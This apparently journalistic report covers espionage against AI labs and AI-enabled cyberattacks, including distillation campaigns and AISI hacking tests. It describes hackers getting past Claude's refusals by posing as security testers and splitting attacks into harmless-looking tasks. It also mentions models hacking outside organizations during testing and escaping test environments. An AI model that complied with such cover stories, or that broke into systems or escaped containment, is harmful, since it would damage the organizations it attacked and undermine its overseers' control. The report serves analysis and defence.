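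The evidence for commercial espionage is no better. Prosecutors have not named a business rival that wanted the recordings. The rival could have been the Saudi AI initiative or a company that Alfozan's venture capital firm hoped to fund, but both are guesses. He may also have wanted the recordings for his own benefit, for example to help him decide when to leave OpenAI and what to do with his shares.

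Clayton named four countries for their technical capability. Saudi Arabia, a US partner, was not among them, and hiding a recorder behind a television takes very little technical skill. A security team that watched only for links to those four countries would have overlooked Alfozan. Treating every Saudi employee as a suspect would have been unfair to nearly all of them and not much more effective. His repeated presence near a room where he had no reason to be was a better clue than his nationality.

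## How do foreign states and rivals obtain AI companies' secrets?

The main ways foreign states and rivals can obtain an AI company's secrets are to use an employee, get someone hired under a false identity, break into its network, or imitate its models through distillation. The public evidence is strongest for employees and distillation. A jury has convicted a Google engineer of economic espionage, and several labs have published figures on distillation campaigns. There is much less evidence that state hackers have broken into frontier labs, although a successful break-in could give them a lab's model weights.

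### Employees

The case of Linwei Ding is the best documented because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI data centers. Starting in May 2022, he copied material from internal documents into notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He eventually took more than 2,000 pages.

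The documents he took described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They didn't include a model, so someone who had them still couldn't run Google's models, but would know a good deal more about building the machines that train such models.

Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up was talking with him about becoming its chief technology officer. By 2023 he was running his own company in Shanghai while Google still employed him, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

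Google discovered Ding's uploads very late. In December 2023 it detected one he had made from China. He told a Google investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as the chief executive of his own company at an investor event in Beijing. While he was in China, a colleague had been scanning his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

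In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and the maximum for espionage is higher. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them, but the jury disagreed. A company may share information widely among its employees and still consider it secret.

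Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent program to link the thefts to the Chinese government. In the application, he wrote about helping China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help Chinese state-controlled organizations. Ding seems to have been more an entrepreneur hoping for the state's support than a recruited agent.

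How much the theft helped China is less clear. The company that the former CIA officer mentioned to senators was still young when Google locked Ding's laptop, and the supercomputer was only a plan.

AI companies constantly hire each other's employees, which makes theft by employees hard to distinguish from an ordinary job change. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong.

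Model weights have also leaked without a break-in, through people with authorized access. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. A year later an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. No government appears to have been behind either leak, and neither model was the most capable of its time.

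There is less public evidence of governments pressuring staff. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic warned in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported the warning alongside the case of a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a data-analysis company with military customers. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that such pressure has occurred.

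The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state-backed threats, said that governments target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. He may be right, though Strider benefits if companies believe him.

The Alfozan case may eventually add to this evidence, but prosecutors have not shown that he made his recordings for a government or a rival.

### Applicants with false identities

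Anthropic was more definite about job applicants. It wrote in the same filing that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to describe past events accurately. In that sentence, however, Anthropic did not name a country, give a number or say whether any of the applicants had got a job.

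North Korea has used this method on a large scale against American companies generally. A worker abroad applies for a remote job with a stolen or borrowed American identity. If the company hires the worker, it mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running and connected. The worker logs in to the laptop from abroad, so the connection appears to come from an American home.

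One such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her operation helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies and brought in about $17 million. In 2024 even a security-training company, KnowBe4, reported that it had hired a North Korean impostor after four video interviews. It found out when his new laptop started loading malicious software.

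These schemes are mainly meant to earn money for the North Korean government, so many of the workers may have no interest in their employers' secrets, but they have the same access as anyone else in the job. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that one scheme had given someone overseas access to files at a California defense contractor that develops AI equipment, including export-controlled technical data. Some workers have also copied company data and threatened to publish it unless the company paid.

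A frontier lab's high pay alone would make it an attractive target for such a worker. There is therefore good evidence that impostors apply to AI companies, and the North Korean cases show that they can get hired. Anthropic's statement does not establish that anyone has obtained a frontier lab's secrets this way.

### Break-ins

In September 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, revealed that they had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, while looking for weaknesses to report. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the researchers went from investigating a software flaw to reaching an internal store of OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours.

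The researchers started on a public forum where OpenAI's customers help each other. The forum ran on another company's software, which had a flaw. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, let the researchers move from the forum to the accounts of people who had signed in there, including an OpenAI employee whose account had access to the internal code.

A lab can therefore protect its most valuable computers well and still expose its source code through a service that nobody considers sensitive. Its security also depends on the other companies whose software it uses. Fixing either of the two flaws would have stopped this attack, which is why security teams try to keep one failure from leading directly to the next.

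To prove they had got in, the researchers submitted a harmless proposal to change some of OpenAI's code. Someone else would normally have to accept such a proposal before it took effect, so submitting it did not show that they could have altered a product. They also deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information, so the test doesn't show how much they could have read or whether they could have reached any model weights.

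OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and later paid the firm $6,500. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have paid much more for the same access, and OpenAI was fortunate that the people who found the flaws reported them.

According to a July 2024 *New York Times* report, a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI in early 2023 and copied details of employees' discussions about the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI.

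States have the motive and the skill to try to obtain these secrets. Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, argued in *25 Years After 9/11*, his written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, that Chinese organizations hack American companies and universities to skip the slow research and development behind new technologies. He was describing Chinese hacking in general rather than a particular attack on a frontier lab.

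In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale. The research institute RAND designed the scale to measure how well a developer protects its model weights. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarized the findings, which came from two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gave a lower rating, placing both companies "below" level 3.

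These ratings describe only how hard a theft would be. No foreign government stole a frontier model's weights in any of the break-ins described here. Because no such theft is yet known, concern about this route is based on known weaknesses and capable adversaries.

### Distillation

The labs have published more figures on distillation than on any other route. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, so that when it closed one, another took its place.

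Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its Gemini model's reasoning. OpenAI told the House China committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The counts are probably reliable, because each question passes through the lab's own servers and leaves a record. Identifying who sent the questions is harder. Anthropic said it had matched network addresses and other technical traces to the three companies, but outsiders cannot check those records. The figures also don't show how much the Chinese models improved.

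#### The Kratsios memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in a memorandum that the government had found "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against US companies, mainly from China. He said the resulting models do not match the full abilities of the originals, but their makers can sell something similar at a lower price and can deliberately remove the originals' safeguards.

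Kratsios promised to warn American companies about the campaigns, help them coordinate their defenses and develop good practices with them. He also said the administration would explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The memorandum gave government backing to what the labs had already said, though the published remarks contain no figures of their own.

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract AI models. That description fits the Hacktron break-in better than distillation, which usually requires only a customer account.

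#### How it differs from stealing weights

Someone who copies weights from a lab's computers without permission has probably broken the federal laws against computer intrusion and theft of trade secrets.

Distillation is much harder to prosecute. The lab sends the model's answers to the customer, so they are not secret from that customer. US trade secret law also treats reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) as a legitimate way to learn a secret. Copyright offers little help, because the US Copyright Office does not register text that has no human author. The lab's simplest complaint is breach of contract, since its terms of service forbid customers to use the answers to build a competing model. It would be difficult to win such a case against a company in China and then collect the money.

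The lab has a stronger case if the customer used false accounts, because the same trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Prosecutors might also try a fraud charge. But they would still have to identify the secret or property that the customer obtained by paying for answers.

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that the lab has not released and that nobody has thought to ask about. A distiller has to start with a reasonably good model of its own, pay for the questions and use its own chips for training. The lab can hinder distillation by closing accounts or showing less of the model's reasoning, and the distiller has to ask more questions with each new release. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24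 hours.

A developer that relied only on distillation would tend to stay behind the company it was copying. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, called China a "fast-following adversary", and distillation suits a follower. A developer could still overtake the company by using distilled answers to catch up and then improving the model with its own research.

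#### China's reply and the sceptics

The Chinese government rejects such accusations, saying that it protects intellectual property and that Washington uses security as an excuse to hold back Chinese companies. When the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model in 2025, the company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which could include text written by other companies' models.

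AI-written text is now all over the internet, so a Chinese model that sounds like ChatGPT may have learned that style from it, even if no one at the company opened a ChatGPT account.

Sceptics also doubt that distillation explains much of China's progress. DeepSeek has published training methods that other researchers have studied and used, and it could hardly have got those from a chatbot's answers. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are also very little text compared with the trillions of words used to train a large model. But 150,000 good answers could matter in the final stages of training, when developers use far smaller collections of carefully chosen examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples at one stage for R1.

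American labs compete with the companies they accuse and would gain from restrictions on Chinese models. They have also trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. This weakens the moral complaint, but it doesn't make Anthropic's figures wrong.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and recommended penalizing those responsible. The labs' figures are good evidence that large campaigns took place, but they don't show that much of China's progress depends on them. Showing that would require comparing Chinese models trained with and without the distilled answers, which only the Chinese companies can easily do.

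Members of Congress disagree less about whether China steals technology than about how to respond. At a hearing of the House China committee on 25 June, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called it "undisputed" that China had stolen intellectual property from American manufacturers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that other speakers cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, is a precedent for their concern. The department ended it in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused it of treating people of Chinese origin as suspects.

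### The House hearing of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The witnesses were Jones and three former officials: H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term; Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI; and Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush. The three former officials broadly agreed that spies now had good reason to target private companies.

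Cilluffo said that an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, would today be "looking at frontier model companies". He thought the government needed to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer held all the important secrets.

McMaster attributed the gap to the agencies' decision after 2001 to move people and money into fighting terrorism, which left fewer resources for tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. He thought counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". IANS's *US warned China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat* (2026) reported that he also warned of an "axis of hostile aggressor states" centered on China and Russia.

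Jones said many U.S. states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying or respond to it. This could matter for AI companies because their offices and data centers are spread across many states, although local police would probably struggle to counter a foreign intelligence service.

Buchanan's proposals were the most concrete. He thought AI could help the agencies detect human spies by analyzing information in ways people can't. He also wanted the government to enforce its chip export controls, which limit the use of stolen weights, much more aggressively, and criticized the Trump administration for loosening them.

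Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, called for stronger partnerships between the agencies and private companies, and for better cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement with safeguards for civil liberties. Elise Stefanik, who led the committee's review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, wanted "preemptive moves" against adversaries, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Neither explained in those opening remarks what their proposals would mean for an AI lab.

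In his report on the hearing, DiMolfetta noted that the White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its orders on quantum computing. Those orders assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies.

The witnesses' reported remarks don't include a new case of theft from a frontier lab. In his written testimony, Jones illustrated Chinese human spying with the 2026 conviction of John Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser. That conviction is evidence of what Chinese intelligence does, but the secrets concerned economic policy. The witnesses were judging where spies would go next, and their experience makes that judgment worth taking seriously.

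### The thefts that stay hidden

Public cases are a poor sample of all thefts because they come mostly from thieves who made a mistake and companies that noticed. Ding's first uploads went undetected for well over a year, and Google might have taken longer to find them if he hadn't appeared on stage in Beijing. An employee who copied the same files and stayed quiet might never have been noticed.

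Organizations often don't know they have been hacked. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had hacked three outside organizations during tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three said they had not detected the hacks. None of the three was a frontier lab, and frontier labs presumably watch their networks more closely. But intelligence operations are also more carefully hidden than such tests.

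Companies that discover a theft may say nothing, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 intrusion. California requires companies to report breaches of personal data, but the theft of a training method may not involve any. KQED similarly noted that no law in force requires labs to disclose when an AI model escapes from its test environment, so a lab's silence does not mean that it has had no incident. Governments also keep quiet, since investigators may prefer to watch a spy for a while and a trial can force them to reveal how they found out.

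Distillation leaves millions of records on the lab's own servers, while a hacker who copies the weights may leave none, so the labs' published figures are weak evidence of which route does more damage.

The lack of known cases does not show whether undetected thefts are common or rare. Treating it as proof of the spies' skill makes the claim that such thefts are common impossible to disprove. Occasionally a lab discovers a theft later, when it recognizes its own code or its model's unusual behavior in a competitor's product. It would not have that opportunity if a government ran the stolen model only inside its own agencies.

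## How does AI change spying and attacks on infrastructure?

AI already makes spying through computer networks faster and lets a small team attack more targets at once, which is good evidence for Clayton's claim that AI "amplifies" existing risks. Whether it also gives attackers new abilities depends on the attacker. In tests in late 2026, AI models broke into well-protected simulated networks without human help, which most criminals could not do before, though the best government hackers presumably could.

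AI could let a foreign intelligence agency attack companies more cheaply, more quickly, or many at a time. It could also get the agency past defenses that had always stopped it. The first three effects mean more of the same attacks, and companies can respond with more of the same defenses, such as quicker repairs and closer monitoring. Attacks that the agency couldn't carry out before are harder to deal with, since some organizations have been safe mainly because few people had the skill to break in.

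Official warnings have moved towards the fourth effect. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, mostly by improving existing methods. Clayton's word "amplifies" is close to that prediction. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand went further, warning in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI was increasing the "sophistication" of threats as well as their speed and scale, and that organizations had months to prepare, not years.

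### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

The most detailed public account of state-linked hackers using AI is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company found that a group it described as Chinese and state-sponsored was using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organizations. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

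Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers got around that by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defenses. They also built a system that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned the networks, looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to attacking and the choice of which data to take.

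Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. If four hours of Claude's work needed ten minutes of the operator's time, one person could in principle run 24 such attacks at once. This is good evidence that AI lets attackers work at greater scale, and probably that it lowers their costs.

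The AI's percentage of the work can understate the human operators' role, though. A password-guessing program also does nearly all the guessing, but the hacker who runs it still matters. The operators' few minutes of work included the decisions that made this an espionage campaign rather than a security test.

The campaign showed little sign of new abilities. The hackers mostly used free, standard security tools, and their own contribution was to connect these tools to Claude. Claude also made mistakes that a competent human would have avoided. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators lost some of the time they had saved to checking its claims.

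Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for on their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that hackers could get so much cooperation from a model that often refuses ordinary users. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a campaign to frighten politicians into restricting open models. Anthropic also had to correct its report, which first put the peak at thousands of requests per second. The corrected figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

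The lack of technical traces is the most serious of these complaints, because without them outsiders can't check why Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The objection that the methods were old doesn't count against Clayton, who claimed only that AI amplifies existing risks.

### Hacking tests in 2026

Models have become much better at hacking since that campaign. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that an AI model had for the first time finished The Last Ones, its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in.

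AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a computer that was connected to the network but had no login for it. The model had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers without further guidance. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

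| OpenAI model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five months of human work that some news reports compared with this run went into building the network, not attacking it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Without a human attempt for comparison, the test can't show how much faster the model was. The cost is easier to judge, since $168 would buy very little of a skilled security tester's time.

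How the models got in is the best evidence so far for the fourth effect. They came up with ways the protected services might fail, designed experiments to check those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier tests. By contrast, the hackers in Anthropic's account had mostly used tools that other people had written.

However, Zero Energy's computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system monitored and responded to alarms. On a real network, an intruder who is active for 15 hours might trigger an alarm and lose access before finishing. The test doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden.

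Other conditions made the task easier. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network and skip the first stage of a normal break-in. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation. It had also turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the models' public versions. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

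Thesis9 reported that AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a human expert working with the model could improve on them. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top tier.

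The pace of improvement may matter more than any single result. AISI tracks the longest hacking tasks that AI models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and later models did better still, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

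A foreign agency can't get the version that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested just by signing up. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and offers fuller help with security work only to approved users. A cover story can defeat such safeguards for a while, as it did when hackers fooled Claude in 2025. An agency could also steal a model's weights or wait for a free model that is good enough. AISI found that freely downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that they might not match the later big jumps, starting with Mythos. If they do, safeguards at American labs will delay a government that is willing to wait by less than a year.

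### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems", and had done so "not in weeks, but in hours". He said he had been told this by General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. *The Economist* quoted Warner, and people on social media were soon writing that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

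Warner was describing an authorized exercise in which government testers used Mythos to look for weaknesses, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats.

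US officials also said that Mythos had found flaws quickly but had not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. If so, "broke into" is wrong, because finding a flaw is often only the start of a break-in. The intruder still has to turn the flaw into a working attack and get past any defenses behind it.

The NSA had made no official statement when International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* covered the dispute, so the public had only Senator Warner's summary of a private briefing. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release and had reason to pick a striking example, though his account could still be true. AISI's December results make it more believable that a model could break into a protected network in hours, although they involved other models and a simulation.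 Judging what Mythos did requires knowing how much access the testers gave it at the start and whether anyone was trying to stop it. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so a foreign hacker would first have to find a way in, which the testers may not have had to do.

### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Clayton named these four countries because of their technical capability, and AI companies have found that hackers linked to each one used language models. The known uses differ considerably.

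The evidence is strongest for China, and it includes more than the September 2025 campaign. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese hacker or group had spent nine months using Claude against Vietnam and seemed to have compromised large telecommunications companies there. In February 2026, Google reported that the Chinese group APT31 had told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert, then used it to analyze flaws and plan tests against American targets.

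The best-known Russian case involves a model that anyone can download. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked to APT28, a group of Russian military hackers. Once on a victim's computer, the malware used Qwen, a Chinese model, to write the commands for collecting files. A programmer could easily have written the same commands in advance, so the benefit was modest. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and could have cut off the hackers' access. But the hackers could then have downloaded Qwen and run it on their own computers.

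Iranian and North Korean hackers have used AI largely to deceive people. Google's February report described the Iranian group APT42 using Gemini to find official email addresses and invent a believable reason to contact someone. A North Korean group used it to research jobs and salaries at defense companies so that its members could pose as recruiters. With AI, hackers who don't write English well can also send fluent emails, without the bad grammar that used to warn recipients.

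North Korea is also the best example of AI giving people an ability they lacked. Anthropic found in August 2025 that some of the North Korean workers who get remote jobs at American companies under false identities seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. Claude enabled them to keep the jobs, which increased the number of people North Korea could use for this work, though it didn't let them do anything a skilled programmer couldn't already do.

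Google said in its February report that it had not seen state-backed groups use AI to gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. That was two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the finding may be out of date. In September, Anthropic published another report on misuse. A public catalog of malware research links that report to 37 separately tracked groups or operations, which suggests that misuse is common but doesn't show how much of it is state-backed.

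Official assessments tend to be broader. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2027 AI-enabled tools would let more governments and other groups break into networks. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they don't document what any of the four governments has done.

AI companies can document only how people use their own services. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 account that it could see only how people used Claude. If a government runs a downloaded model on its own computers, as a careful intelligence agency would want to, no AI company can see its questions, and investigators can't always tell afterwards whether a person or a model wrote the attack code. The public record therefore contains the least information about this kind of use.

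### Finding flaws to repair or exploit

Clayton's contrast between "very good purposes" and "nefarious purposes" applies particularly well to the search for software flaws. Engineers look for flaws and may then build a working attack to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Hackers may take the same steps to exploit it. A model that helps with these steps can't reliably distinguish an engineer's request from a hacker's.

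AI has substantial benefits for defenders. Between April and late May 2026, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws while about 200 organizations used it to check their own code, according to International Business Times. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Defenders can also use AI to detect intruders and automate their response, according to joint work by the AI Security Institute and the NCSC.

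The owner of a program has some advantages over attackers. Mozilla can search its code for flaws before releasing it, and each repair protects every user who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the owner missed, or one that the owner has fixed but the user hasn't yet updated to remove.

Publishing a software patch can help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Suppose a company takes two days to install a patch. If attackers need three days to turn the patch into a working attack, the company is protected in time. If AI cuts that to three hours, the company is exposed for 45 hours.

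The NCSC warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had already fallen to days and that AI could cut it to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Much of the internet went through such a race five days after Clayton's interview. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a website's server without logging in.

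Researchers had suspected one weakness since 2024 but couldn't work out how anyone would exploit it. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that researchers then found a way with the help of OpenAI's models. The weakness had been there for years, so AI "amplified" an existing risk in the sense Clayton had described.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is plausible but hard to prove, since a spy agency that already knew about them would have kept quiet. The researchers planned to keep the details secret until the patches were ready, which usually gives defenders a head start, but the details leaked.

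Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. For those hours, website owners had no patch to install. Many, including government agencies and media organizations, took their sites offline. Popular AI (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that the shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. AI also helped test the patches, so both attackers and defenders were using it.

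The public evidence doesn't establish who the attackers were. The security firm watchTowr reported some of the first attempts but didn't name the attackers or estimate how many organizations they had compromised, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). SC Media UK found that by 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass break-ins. The quick response may have prevented them. Some intruders may also have got in and stayed hidden, as spies generally prefer to do.

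After 21 October, each website's security depended mostly on how soon its owner installed the patch. AI had sped up the search for the flaws and helped with the repair, but it couldn't ensure that administrators installed the patch promptly. In large organizations, testing and installing patches on connected systems can take weeks or months, as two senators noted in a November letter to Clayton published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). Rushing is also risky, because a badly tested patch can cause an outage.

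### Why infrastructure is harder to repair

Critical infrastructure is at a disadvantage in this race. A water company may run its pumps with decades-old control software and have to wait for a planned shutdown to change anything. Sometimes the manufacturer no longer exists and nobody is writing patches. Geller (2026) reported in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that the common flaws AI discovered in internet-connected devices showed how weak critical infrastructure still is. Finding flaws more cheaply helps a utility only if it can then repair or replace the device.

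The NCSC expects some systems to keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion to be more vulnerable. It sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if their security does not improve. Large banks and technology companies will probably keep up, but a small town's water company with perhaps one person looking after its computers probably won't.

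To disrupt a utility's service, an attacker who has broken into its office computers usually still has to reach the separate computers that control the machinery and understand what they do. Models are starting to do this in simulations. A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it (Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). Like AISI's other tests, this one did not penalize failed attempts. In a real attack, each failure would give the utility's engineers a chance to notice the attacker if they were monitoring the system.

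The state-linked cases that Anthropic, Google and the Ukrainian team described were about collecting information or getting paid, and none involved cutting off power or water. But a spy who enters a power company's network to study it can come back to cause damage, and the company may not be able to tell which the intruder intends. In February 2024, US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had hidden in some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a conflict. Those intrusions began well before AI could have done most of the hacking. Utilities that couldn't find human intruders for five years are vulnerable with or without AI, and some of the remedies also predate it, such as disconnecting control systems from the internet and checking who logs in to them.

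## Does leading in AI protect the United States from espionage?

Leading in AI gives the United States better tools against spies, but it doesn't keep spies out of AI companies, and it gives them more to steal. Clayton's remedy can work only if American organizations use the best models to defend themselves before adversaries have similar ones, and if the labs can protect what they build from theft.

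In his reported remarks on CNBC, Clayton said that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries, but he did not explain why. He seems to have reasoned that adversaries are developing AI too, and that stronger AI gives whoever has it an advantage in both attack and defense, so they would gain that advantage if the United States did not stay ahead.

Both premises are well supported. Hackers linked to all four countries Clayton named already use AI, and the newest models succeed in simulated break-ins where older ones failed. The premises show that falling behind in AI would be dangerous, but they don't show that leading would keep the United States safe, because an adversary with weaker AI can still bribe an engineer and a company with access to the best AI may not use it.

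### What a lead is good for

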